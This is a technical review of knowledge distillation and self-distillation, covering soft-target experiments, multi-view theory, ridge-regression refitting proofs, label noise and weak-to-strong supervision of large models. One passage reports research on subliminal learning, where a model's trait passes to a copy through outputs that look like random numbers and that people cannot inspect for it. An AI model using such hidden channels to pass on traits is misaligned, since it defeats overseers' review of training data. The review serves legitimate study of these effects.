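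Shuffling keeps the probabilities of the wrong classes but randomly reassigns them among those classes. Suppose the teacher's output for a picture of a dog is 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for wolf, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for lorry. After shuffling, it might be 0.7 for dog, 0.02 for wolf, 0.2 for cat and 0.08 for lorry. The teacher's confidence and the entropy of its output stay the same, but the target no longer shows that this dog looks like a wolf.

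| DenseNet (depth–growth) | Labels only, error (%) | Teacher's outputs (%) | Outputs and labels (%) | Confidence weighting (%) | Shuffled outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112–33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 90–60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| 80–80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| 80–120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 | 17.12 | 16.34 |

On average, the teacher's intact outputs reduced the error by 1.0 points, shuffled outputs by 0.4 and confidence weighting by 0.1. Furlanello and colleagues write that weighting helped three of the four networks, but in their table it helped two, left one unchanged and made one worse. Reweighting images therefore explains little of the gain from intact outputs. Shuffled outputs helped all four networks, giving each between a quarter and three fifths of that gain.

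If the shuffle changes each time an image appears, every wrong class gets the same probability on average. Shuffling then leaves only label smoothing whose strength depends on the image, much like the adaptive smoothing of Zhang and Sabuncu. The rest of the gain depends on which wrong class has which probability. Each figure seems to come from a single run, and sampling error alone is about 0.4 points, so the exact shares of the gain are uncertain. But the order of the three columns (intact outputs, shuffled outputs, labels only) is the same in all four networks, which is harder to explain by chance.

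The method was less reliable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, which has only nine wrong classes per image, five of eight networks improved and three got slightly worse. For a language model, perplexity on test text fell from 71.87 to 68.56, but only when the student also trained on the true next words. Furlanello and colleagues suggest the student needed the true words because the language teachers were far from fitting their training text, whereas the image teachers classified nearly all their training images correctly.

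They also tried four wide ResNets as weaker teachers. The student was the 90–60 DenseNet, which has an error of 17.69 per cent when trained on labels.

| Teacher's error (%) | DenseNet student's error (%) |
|---|---|
| 19.08 | 16.79 |
| 20.88 | 17.52 |
| 25.32 | 18.49 |
| 30.05 | 24.93 |

Every student beat its teacher, as in claim (a). Only the students of the two best teachers beat the same DenseNet trained on labels, and the second gain is too small to mean much. The students appear to have trained without labels, which makes this a severe test. Even so, training on the outputs of a teacher 1.4 points worse than the student gave a result 0.9 points better than training on labels. Those outputs must have contained something more useful to this student than the one-hot labels, but the experiment had no shuffled version, so it can't show whether the benefit came from class similarity or softness.

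### Several views of the same object

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) use a theory about the structure of the data to explain what a network could learn from another of the same design trained on the same images. A picture often contains more evidence than a classifier needs. For example, wheels are enough to recognise a car, and so are headlights. Allen-Zhu and Li call such data "multi-view".

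Suppose there are two classes, cars and cats. Cars have wheels and headlights, and cats have ears and eyes. In 80 per cent of pictures both features of the class are visible, and in the other 20 per cent only one is, with either feature equally likely. Most pictures also contain a faint trace of the other class, such as headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes.

A network trained on labels starts by learning one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which one. Suppose it learns wheels and ears. It then correctly classifies all the training pictures that show both features of their class and half of those that show only one, which together make up 90 per cent of the training set. These pictures now produce almost no gradient, and the remaining 10 per cent are too few for it to learn the other features from. It memorises them by their irrelevant details instead,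 so its accuracy is 100 per cent on the training pictures but 90 per cent on new ones.

A second network with different starting weights may learn to detect headlights and eyes. Given a picture of a car whose headlights resemble eyes, it assigns a small probability to "cat". The first network does not respond to eyes, so it assigns "cat" almost none. If the first network then trains on the second network's outputs, it can match them only by learning to detect eyes. It could not learn this from the label "car", because it already classifies the picture correctly.

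For each class, the two networks have a one in two chance of having learned different features. On average, then, self-distillation cuts the first network's error on new pictures from 10 to 5 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li describe self-distillation as implicitly combining two networks into an ensemble and distilling it into one network. They prove a general version in which a share μ of the data shows only one feature properly. Ordinary training gives an error of about 0.5μ, self-distillation gives at most 0.26μ, and a large enough ensemble gives almost none.

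The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The network has two layers, there are very many classes, and no label is wrong.
- Each class has two features, unrelated to those of any other class. For the result on self-distillation, both must also be about equally strong.
- The student has already trained on labels. The distillation step raises a class's output where the student's probability is below the teacher's, and never lowers one, so the student mostly adds features to those it has.
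- The teacher and student start from independent random weights. If they are identical, the distillation step changes nothing.

Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support the idea that images contain several sufficient features. They trained classifiers on the intermediate outputs of a fixed ResNet, first using all of the outputs and then only an eighth of them. In one case, the accuracy of single classifiers fell from 76.1 to 69.2 per cent, while an ensemble's fell only from 79.6 to 78.2. Self-distillation improved the accuracy of six ResNets on CIFAR-100 by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. It generally did not help models that can only combine a fixed set of features, as expected if the benefit comes from learning new features.

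The theory suggests that a weak teacher could help if it has learned a feature that the student lacks, and a less accurate network may well have done so. This fits Luan and colleagues' finding that an early classifier correctly labels some images that all the later ones get wrong. However, Allen-Zhu and Li prove nothing about unequal networks, and their assumption of independent starting weights excludes most components of one model. Two sub-networks formed by dropout have largely the same features, yet R-Drop improved translation by making them agree.

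Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, raised two objections. The first was that if each student adds its own features to its teacher's, a chain of students should keep improving. They ran three rounds in twelve settings on CIFAR-10. Accuracy improved in the first round in eleven settings, but in every round in only two. One ResNet-18 went from 95.57 per cent to 95.80, then back to 95.58 and 95.62. The theory also predicts shrinking gains, which weakens this evidence. In the example with cars and cats, the error would go from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, and on CIFAR-10 the later gains would be hard to tell from the variation between runs. But the theory does not predict that accuracy will fall back.

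Their other objection is that a student never matched an ensemble that taught it, even though the theorem implies that it can. Allen-Zhu and Li's own results have the same gap. On CIFAR-100, one ensemble of ten networks scored 81.1 per cent and its student scored 79.0. In practice, students evidently learn only some of what their teachers' outputs contain. Pham and colleagues also found that each round made the student's logits more similar to its teacher's, which would leave less to learn each time.

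### Better teachers that teach worse

If class similarities matter, removing them from a teacher should make it less useful, even if it becomes more accurate. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* reports such a case on MNIST. A teacher trained with dropout on one-hot labels had an error of 0.67 per cent, and its student had an error of 0.74 per cent. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59 per cent, but its student had a higher one, 0.91 per cent. The smoothed teacher did not use dropout, so the two teachers differed in more than their labels.

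In a cleaner experiment on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 taught AlexNet, a much older and weaker design, which trained only on the teacher's outputs. Label smoothing made the teacher more accurate, up to a strength of 0.6. But students of smoothed teachers did no better than AlexNet trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse. When the teacher was trained without smoothing and its outputs were softened by temperature, all the students beat that baseline.

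This happens because smoothed labels train the network to place every image of a class at the same distance from all the other classes in the last layer before the logits. A dog that looks like a wolf and a dog that looks like a cat then end up in nearly the same place and can no longer be told apart by their logits. To measure how much information is lost, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* estimates how much information the difference between two logits carries about which of 600 training images produced it. The maximum is log 600, or about 6.4. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially in the smoothed network, where it ended slightly above log 2, or about 0.7. At log 2, the logits carry only enough information to identify which of the two classes the image belongs to.

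A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it teaches. This implies that training a model's auxiliary classifier on smoothed labels could make it more accurate but its soft targets less informative. Researchers have since disputed how general the effect is, and both experiments here used a separate teacher model.

### Students that match their teacher less closely

A student can become less accurate as it copies its teacher more closely, although the information view seems to imply that it should copy the teacher as exactly as possible. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity, which is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's on test images. They trained students only on the teacher's outputs. When a ResNet-56 taught another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the student was more accurate than the teacher.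 Adding artificial images to the student's training set raised its fidelity, but its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

A student that is more accurate than its teacher must eventually lose that advantage as it matches the teacher more closely, since a perfect copy makes all of the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, higher fidelity went with slightly higher accuracy, because the ensemble was much better than its student. If the teacher is weaker than the student, copying it exactly makes the student less accurate, so any gain must come from an imperfect match.

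Students also normally match their teachers imperfectly. A ResNet-20 student gave the same top answer as a teacher with the same architecture on only 79 per cent of the training images after 300 epochs, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues traced this to the optimisation. The student reached almost complete agreement when they started it at least three eighths of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights, but it settled on a different solution when they started it a quarter of the way or less.

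These results are consistent with multi-view theory, in which a student's predictions differ from its teacher's wherever the student's own features are better. But they count against measuring the value of soft targets by how closely the student copies the teacher. They also suggest that an earlier copy of a network is an unusual teacher, because its student often starts at or near the teacher's weights, where near-perfect copying is possible.

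### Subliminal learning

Outputs can also carry information that people cannot see in them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect as subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy often named the same animal as its favourite.

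The effect also occurs in small image classifiers, where it is easier to analyse. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses a network with ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three auxiliary outputs that correspond to no digit. The teacher learns the digits through the ten ordinary outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' version, such a student classified more than half of the test digits correctly.

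Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached 75.2 per cent accuracy in a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. With different starting weights, the student got 9.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The information passed through the layers that both kinds of output share. Accuracy was still 73.1 per cent when only these layers could change, but 8.4 per cent when only the auxiliary output layer could change.

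A short calculation, which simplifies theirs, shows why the starting weights matter. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights from learning the digits. If d is small and the student still has the original weights, the two networks' auxiliary outputs differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix of slopes of these outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

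d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all. If d was a single step that reduced the loss on the digits, the student's step reduces that loss too, although the student has seen neither digits nor labels. With different starting weights, the outputs differ mainly for reasons unrelated to d, and the argument fails.

Real training takes many steps, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Li and colleagues found that the student's steps were only weakly aligned with the digit task, but the alignment stayed positive and added up. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students get better as the teacher learns more, then worse once the teacher has moved too far from their shared starting point. In language models, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect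 only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to fixed weights, and not when all the weights could change. Even with LoRA, it appeared mostly when the test used the same opening instructions as the training. One model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with matching instructions and 12.9 per cent with none, against 8.9 per cent before training. In small networks, however, subliminal learning works even when all the weights can change.

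### What this means for components of one model

Components of the same model usually share much more than their initial weights, so training one to match another could change predictions that the soft targets do not cover. A weak teacher might pass on both useful features and wrong labels it has memorised this way, and inspecting its outputs would not reveal either.

When the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, d points back towards the old weights, and the calculation suggests that the soft targets pull the whole network towards its earlier state. This would act as a penalty on moving away from the old weights, much as Shen and colleagues' method penalises changes in the predictions.

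Both implications are extrapolations, since none of these experiments trained components of one network together. Ordinary distillation also gives a reason for doubt. Stanton and colleagues started some students from their teacher's initial weights, and those students agreed with the teacher on 77.1 per cent of test images, compared with 77.2 per cent for students started from random weights. The shared start made almost no difference, perhaps because both networks had moved too far from it.

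Subliminal learning also conflicts with multi-view theory, in which a teacher is useful because it started from different weights than its student and learned different features. In subliminal learning, the teacher has an effect only because both started from the same weights. A direct test would have a shallow classifier teach a deep one in the same network, once with its wrong-class probabilities intact and once with them shuffled. The closest existing case is Touvron and colleagues' co-trained sub-networks, where the teacher's top answer alone worked as well as its full probabilities.

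## Refitting a model to its own predictions

We can calculate in advance exactly what ridge regression, a standard method of predicting numbers, will learn when it is refitted to its own predictions. Nobody can do this for deep networks such as born-again networks, where a new copy of the network trains on the old copy's outputs. Ridge regression has a single solution for a given dataset, so any change in the student's predictions comes from fitting twice, not from different starting weights or features the teacher learned.

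### Strong and weak directions

Ridge regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features. It chooses the weights β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where each row of X holds the features of one training example, y holds the labels, and the penalty λ discourages large weights. Kernel ridge regression works with a measure of similarity between examples instead of the features themselves, which lets it fit curves as well as straight lines. In both forms, the predictions for the training examples are

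ŷ = K(K + λI)⁻¹y

where K is the table of similarities between every pair of training examples (XXᵀ in the linear form) and I is the identity matrix.

The eigenvectors of K are patterns of values across the training examples, and any set of labels is a sum of such patterns. Each pattern, or direction, has an eigenvalue d. Directions with large eigenvalues tend to be broad trends that many examples share, while those with small ones tend to be fine differences between similar examples. Ridge regression multiplies the part of the labels that lies along a direction by

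s = d/(d + λ)

If a second model with the same penalty then trains on ŷ instead of y, it multiplies by s again, for a total factor of s². The table shows the effect on a strong direction and a weak one.

| Fit | Factor for d = 10 | Factor for d = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 10 |
| One refit | 0.83 | 0.008 | 100 |
| Two refits | 0.75 | 0.0008 | 1,000 |
| Labels, λ = 2.1 | 0.83 | 0.045 | 18 |

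The first refit removes about a tenth of what remained of the strong direction and nine tenths of what remained of the weak one. Raising the penalty has a different effect, as the last row shows. A penalty of 2.1 shrinks the strong direction exactly as much as one refit does, but leaves over five times as much of the weak direction. In a single ridge fit, the ratio between the two factors stays below the ratio between the eigenvalues, which is 100 here, however large the penalty. Two refits raise the ratio between the factors to 1,000.

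With no penalty, s is 1 for every direction the model can fit, so refitting changes nothing. This kind of self-distillation can therefore only amplify regularisation that is already there.

### Why too many rounds underfit

Mobahi and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2020. In their version, each round finds the function with the smallest penalty, for example the smoothest one, whose mean squared error on the current targets is at most a fixed ε. The effective λ therefore changes from round to round. Let b be the total factor for a direction after t fits, counting the first. For two directions with eigenvalues d_k > d_j, they show that

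b_k / b_j ≥ [(r − 1 + d_min/d_j) / (r − 1 + d_min/d_k)]ᵗ

where d_min is the smallest eigenvalue and r = ‖y‖/√(nε) compares the size of the n labels with the permitted error. The expression in square brackets is greater than 1, so this lower limit on the ratio grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The model comes to rely on fewer and fewer directions.

Refitting cannot continue indefinitely, because each round's predictions are smaller than its targets. Once the mean square of the targets falls to ε, predicting zero everywhere is accurate enough and has the smallest possible penalty, so the model collapses to zero and stays there. Mobahi and colleagues prove that at least (r − 1)/κ rounds are possible before this collapse, where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and the theorem holds for that many rounds. If r is 10 and κ is 3, the guarantee is three rounds. The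 eigenvalues of real data usually differ by much more than a factor of three, so the guarantee can be less than one round.

Mobahi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 11 noisy points from a sine wave. Refitting at first brought the curve closer to the true wave, then flattened it too much, and the solution collapsed after the fourth fit. In their experiments with ResNets and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round, while test accuracy first rose and then declined. They also trained networks on the true labels, stopping each one when its training loss matched that of a self-distilled network. These networks performed differently on test data from the self-distilled ones, as one would expect if refitting does more than loosen the fit to the data.

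### Keeping the true labels

Most distillation also uses the true labels, which weakens the effect. The mixing weight α has so far stayed between 0 and 1. In ridge regression it can usefully take any value, and theorists usually write it as ξ. The student's targets are then (1 − ξ)y + ξŷ, and the total factor for a direction is

s(1 − ξ + ξs)

With λ = 1 and ξ = 0.5, this is 0.87 for the strong direction in the table and 0.050 for the weak one. The value for the strong direction is about midway between those for the first fit and the full refit, and the value for the weak one is six times what it would be without labels.

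Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, worked out what happens when this continues for many rounds, with the same labels mixed in each time. Each round turns the previous factor b into s(1 − ξ + ξb). For ξ below 1, these factors settle at

d/(d + λ/(1 − ξ))

This is the factor of a single ridge fit with the penalty λ/(1 − ξ). With ξ = 0.5, endless self-distillation has the same result as doubling the penalty once, and the model never collapses. In their examples, it usually took fewer than ten rounds to reach this result. True labels also stop the steady removal of weak directions, because the ratio between strong and weak factors need not keep growing from one round to the next. Raising the penalty could therefore replace running many rounds with a fixed mixing weight.

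A finite number of rounds gives a different result, and so does a mixing weight outside the usual range. If ξ is −1, the targets are 2y − ŷ, which are the labels plus the teacher's residuals. The factor becomes s(2 − s), which rises from 0.91 to 0.99 in the strong direction and from 0.091 to 0.17 in the weak one. A negative weight therefore undoes some of the shrinkage, which helps if the penalty was too large. If ξ is 2, the targets are 2ŷ − y, so the teacher's predictions lie halfway between the labels and the targets. The factor falls to 0.74 in the strong direction and to −0.07 in the weak one.

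Borup and Andersen give a formula for the best ξ in each round. The student's predictions lie on a straight line through the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained without labels, and ξ sets the position on that line. The best ξ brings the predictions closest to the correct answers on held-out data, and the resulting position need not lie between the two models. Borup and Andersen also applied the formula to a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where it is only an approximation. The formula did about as well there as the best of ten fixed weights and required only one extra training run per round.

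### When the student must improve

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, proved that a student with the best mixing weight beats its teacher at almost every penalty. Let R(λ) be the teacher's expected squared error on new data and R′ its slope as the penalty increases. Let D be the mean squared difference, also on new data, between the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained on them alone. If D is not zero, the best mixing weight and the resulting error are

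ξ* = −λR′/(2D)

R* = R − λ²R′²/(4D)

The student is strictly better unless R′ is zero, which happens at the best penalty. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the data. The true relationship need not be linear, and the new data may come from a different source than the training data. But the theorem requires squared error, the same penalty for teacher and student, and the best value of ξ.

The formula follows from the slope of s with respect to λ, which is −d/(d + λ)². The difference s² − s is exactly λ times this slope, so moving the targets from the labels towards the teacher's predictions changes the model in the same direction as raising the penalty. A small mixing weight ξ acts roughly like a penalty of λ(1 + ξ). The best ξ is therefore positive when the penalty is too small and negative when it is too large. If the model already shrinks slightly too much, any weight between 0 and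 1 adds to the excess shrinkage.

So the guarantee is less surprising than it first sounds. A teacher with the wrong penalty can always be improved by changing the penalty, and distillation is another way to make much the same correction. It is harder to beat a teacher that already has the best penalty. Dang and colleagues show that the best combination of penalty and mixing weight does so if

D < λ²R″/2

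at the teacher's best λ, where R″ measures how sharply the error curve bends there. They checked this on four datasets. The condition held for predicting comments on blog posts and for measurements of air quality, and distillation beat the best ridge fit on both. It failed for crime rates and for CIFAR-10 images described by a pretrained network's features, and there distillation brought no gain over the best penalty.

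The best mixing weight, ξ*, can be estimated from the training data without searching over values or holding out a validation set. The estimate becomes exact as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. A good mixing weight can compensate for a very poor choice of penalty. In one theoretical case, with equally informative features and a fifth as many features as examples, a teacher trained with almost no penalty produced a student whose error was within 0.01 per cent of the lowest possible.

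### More rounds and more freedom

Repeating the process can help further if the settings change each time. As Dang and colleagues describe it, Divyansh Pareek, Simon Du and Sewoong Oh extended the analysis to several rounds in 2024, choosing a new penalty and mixing weight for each. In their analysis, the gains depend on how the true signal lines up with the directions of the data. They assume that the true relationship is linear and measure the error only at the training inputs. Dang and colleagues prove that the error on new data never rises from one round to the next if each round uses the best weight. This is consistent with the collapse that Mobahi and colleagues describe, because the best weight can be zero or negative, whereas their students always train on the teacher's predictions alone.

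*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) compares self-distillation with the family of spectral shrinkage estimators. This family includes any method that multiplies each direction by a factor that depends only on its eigenvalue, such as ridge regression or gradient descent stopped after a fixed number of steps. Principal components regression, which keeps the strongest directions and discards the rest, belongs to the family or comes arbitrarily close to it.

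Their first result is for data in which the features vary equally in all directions except for k special ones, called spikes, where they vary more. In that case, k rounds of self-distillation achieve the lowest prediction error of any method in the family, and fewer rounds do not. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true relationship is linear, with independent noise.
- The numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.
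- The spikes differ in strength, and the true signal has a part along each of them and a part outside them.

Without spikes, ridge regression with the right penalty is already the best method in the family, so self-distillation cannot improve on it. Ridge regression has only one number to adjust, the penalty λ, so its factors always lie on a curve of the form d/(d + λ). When some directions contain much more of the signal than others, the best factors may not lie on any such curve. Each round of self-distillation adds another penalty and another mixing weight, which allow a more complicated curve.

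However, the best settings look little like ordinary distillation, because k of the k + 1 penalties are negative, which rewards large weights instead of discouraging them. Lecoiu and colleagues also show that the same predictor is a weighted sum of k + 1 ridge fits, all trained on the true labels. The advantage therefore comes from the flexible curve and can be obtained without one model imitating another.

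The November 2026 version drops the assumption about spikes. With one fixed positive penalty, freely chosen mixing weights and enough rounds, self-distillation can get arbitrarily close to the best continuous shrinkage curve. Negative penalties are then unnecessary, but the mixing weights may still be far outside 0 to 1. These weights can also be estimated from the training data if the number of rounds grows slowly with the number of examples.

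### Noisy labels

Shrinkage is most useful when the labels are unreliable, because fitting similar examples together averages out some of their errors. Suppose ten training examples have identical features of length 1, the true answer is 1 for each, and each label has an independent random error with variance σ². Ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 0.91 times the average of the ten labels. This prediction has variance 0.083σ², about a twelfth of the variance of a single label, but it is biased and is 0.09 too low on average.

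A student trained on these predictions gives 0.83 times the average. The variance falls only a little further, to 0.068σ², because nearly all of the averaging has already happened in the teacher, but the bias almost doubles, to 0.17. The refit reduces the expected squared error only if σ² is above about 1.5, so the typical error in a label would have to be larger than the answer itself.

The same reasoning applies to each direction separately. If the true signal along a direction has squared size m² and the noise has variance σ², the best factor is m²/(m² + σ²). Refitting helps when this factor is below the midpoint between s and s². For the strong direction in the table above, this means m² must be less than about 6.6σ². For the weak one, m² must be less than about σ²/19, because the first fit has already removed most of that direction.

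Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, derived this trade-off for every mixing weight. They measure the error in the model's weights instead of in its predictions. Along each direction, the squared bias is proportional to

(1 − s)²(1 + ξs)²

and the variance to

s²(1 − ξ(1 − s))²

As ξ rises from 0 to 1, the bias grows and the variance falls. The best ξ increases with the noise in the labels, and with enough noise it exceeds 1. Das and Sanghavi call this "anti-learning", since the label then has a negative weight. A ξ above 1 can help because training on the teacher's predictions alone (ξ = 1) reduces the factor only from s to s², and very noisy labels may need more shrinkage than that. If the labels are pure noise, the best factor is zero, which a single direction reaches at ξ = 1/(1 − s), and this is always above 1.

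They were also the first to find a condition under which the best self-distillation beats the best penalty. The condition holds, for example, when the signal is largest along the strongest direction, smaller along the next, and so on. The weak directions then contain mostly noise, and refitting removes them more thoroughly than any single penalty can. They proved that for some data, no mixing weight improves on the best penalty at any noise level.

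The experiments used a softmax classifier trained on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-34, with a share of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. The table shows how many points of test accuracy the student gained over its teacher when it trained on the teacher's outputs alone, averaged over three runs.

| Wrong labels (%) | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
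| 10 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

With clean labels, self-distillation was useless or slightly harmful, but on all three sets of photographs it helped more as the share of wrong labels rose. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, the gain was 4.19 points when the wrong labels came from similar classes, such as "shark" for a ray, twice the gain when they did not. Raising the weight ξ above 1 also helped. On Caltech-256 with half the labels wrong, the gain rose from 8.54 points at ξ = 1 to 10.04 at ξ = 1.5. With features from a VGG network, it rose from 2.01 points at ξ = 1 to 5.86 at ξ = 3.5, the best of the weights tried.

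A best weight of 3.5 suggests that the teacher's penalty was much too small for labels this noisy. Das and Sanghavi used the same standard penalty for teacher and student in these experiments, so the figures compare distillation with a badly tuned teacher. The figures are good evidence that self-distillation reduces the harm from wrong labels, but a larger penalty might have produced much of the same improvement.

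Das and Sanghavi also proved a result for classification with cross-entropy, where two classes are equally common and a share p of the labels in each has been switched. For a certain range of p, the teacher misclassifies every example with a switched label, while the student trained on its outputs classifies every example correctly. At one setting of the penalty, the theorem covers values of p from 37.5 to 46.1 per cent. The teacher has little confidence in the wrong labels, because the other examples of the class pull its outputs towards the correct one. Training the student on these outputs is enough to correct the predictions, but it also makes the student less confident on the correctly labelled examples.

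The theorem relies on strong assumptions, though. Examples from the same class must all be equally similar to each other, and examples from different classes must not be similar at all. The theorem also treats the training set as the whole population. It therefore explains how a student can recover the true labels of its own training examples, which is not quite the same as doing better on examples that neither model has seen.

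### The path of training

All these results compare finished models. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, instead study the training process, and argue that distillation helps by speeding up training, not by improving the final model. Their main case covers linear and logistic regression, among others. The teacher uses all the features, the student uses only some of them, and neither has a penalty that would bias the result. They prove that a student trained on the teacher's predictions ends up with the same weights as one trained on the labels.

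With a teacher, the student's weights follow a smoother path during training. Suppose examples of a certain kind belong to class 1 seven times out of ten. Their labels jump between 0 and 1, pushing the student's weights in different directions. A good teacher gives 0.7 every time, which keeps the average push the same but removes the randomness that comes from the labels. In the theorem, the benefit grows with the variance of the labels and disappears when the features determine the label completely.

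They tested this with language models, using GPT-2 medium as the teacher and GPT-2 small as the student. They sorted web text by how uncertain a model was about the next token and trained on each group separately. The distilled student reached a given loss in fewer steps in every group, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text.

This theorem is consistent with the ridge results, because refitting without a penalty also leaves the end point of ridge regression unchanged. But a model that teaches itself gains little from this mechanism. If teacher and student have the same features and data, the student's end point is the model the teacher has already reached, and the time spent training the teacher cancels any time saved. The mechanism may still matter when training stops early, as it usually does for large networks, since a student with less noise in its updates will be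 closer to its end point when training stops.

### How much of this applies to networks

The ridge results are mathematically linked to deep learning because very wide networks trained with small steps behave like kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Practical networks are narrower, their features change during training, and they are more often trained with cross-entropy than with squared error. The ridge results can therefore suggest hypotheses about practical networks, but experiments have to confirm them.

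Nagarajan and colleagues showed in 2023 that the effect needs no explicit penalty. They considered linear regression by gradient descent from zero weights, which learns directions with large eigenvalues first. After training for time T, a model has learned a share 1 − exp(−dT) of a direction with eigenvalue d. If a student trains on this model's outputs, its overall share is the product of the two models' shares, just as the factors of two ridge fits multiply. They proved that when the student and a model trained on labels have learned the same share of one direction, the student has learned less of any direction with a smaller eigenvalue.

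For example, take eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1, and let teacher and student each train for a time of 3. The student learns 90 per cent of the strong direction and 7 per cent of the weak one. A model trained on the labels has learned 21 per cent of the weak direction by the time it has learned 90 per cent of the strong one. Nagarajan and colleagues also saw this pattern in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They connect it with their finding that student image classifiers are less confident than their teachers on examples where the teachers' confidence was already low. On most of those examples, the teacher, the student or both were wrong. The students corrected some of their teachers' mistakes there but also made new ones.

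Stronger regularisation should help networks that overfit and harm those that underfit. Some of their results for teachers and students of the same design allow a rough check of this. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Task and network | Teacher, training data | Teacher, test data | Student, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 99.97 | 72.52 | 74.55 |
| The same with 20% wrong labels | 99.9 | 69.8 | 72.7 |
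| Film reviews, small RoBERTa | 100.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 69.35 | 69.35 |
| Sentence inference, medium RoBERTa | 88.2 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Duplicate questions, small RoBERTa | 85.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

With some exceptions, the students improved only where the teacher had fitted its training data almost perfectly. The gain was also larger when there were wrong labels. In ridge regression, the best mixing weight is negative when the teacher underfits, but these students used positive weights. One exception was a MobileNet with 89 per cent training accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which still gained half a point from self-distillation. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so the agreement with the theory is suggestive at best.

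In ridge regression, it is fairly clear when a well-chosen penalty would do the same job as self-distillation. It would when the features vary equally in all directions, and also in the limit of many rounds with a fixed share of true labels. It would not when the signal is concentrated in the directions where the features vary most, and self-distillation beat the best penalty on two of the four real datasets that Dang and colleagues tested. The answer is much less certain for networks. The early-stopping comparison by Mobahi and colleagues suggests that refitting does something different from a looser fit, but it does not compare self-distillation with a carefully tuned penalty. Self-distillation also adds a mixing weight to tune, so a fair test would have to tune the ordinary network's settings equally thoroughly.

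## Why a strong student need not copy a weak teacher's errors

A student that learns only from a weaker teacher's outputs can outperform the teacher only if it doesn't copy all of its mistakes. In ridge regression, refitting to the teacher's predictions removes some mistakes by shrinking directions that contain mostly noise, even when teacher and student are the same model. A stronger student may also have better features than its teacher, and theoretical work gives several conditions under which such a student avoids copying mistakes.

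### Small models supervising GPT-4

The experiments behind most of this theory come from OpenAI. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, which works only while people can judge those answers. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not be able to tell whether it is safe to run. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed studying this problem by analogy, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

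For the language tasks, a small pretrained model was trained on the true labels for half the data and then labelled the other half. A large pretrained model, the student, was trained on those labels, and a second copy of it was trained on true labels for comparison. The main measure, the "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the student only equals its teacher and 1 if it matches the copy trained on true labels. The largest model was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

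| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% with the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays poor |

The last task is the closest to the original problem, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots, and it had the worst results.

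Larger students agreed less often with their teacher's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues then added a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. Their announcement reported that GPT-4, trained this way with a GPT-2-level teacher, performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The term had little effect, or even lowered accuracy, when teacher and student were close in size.

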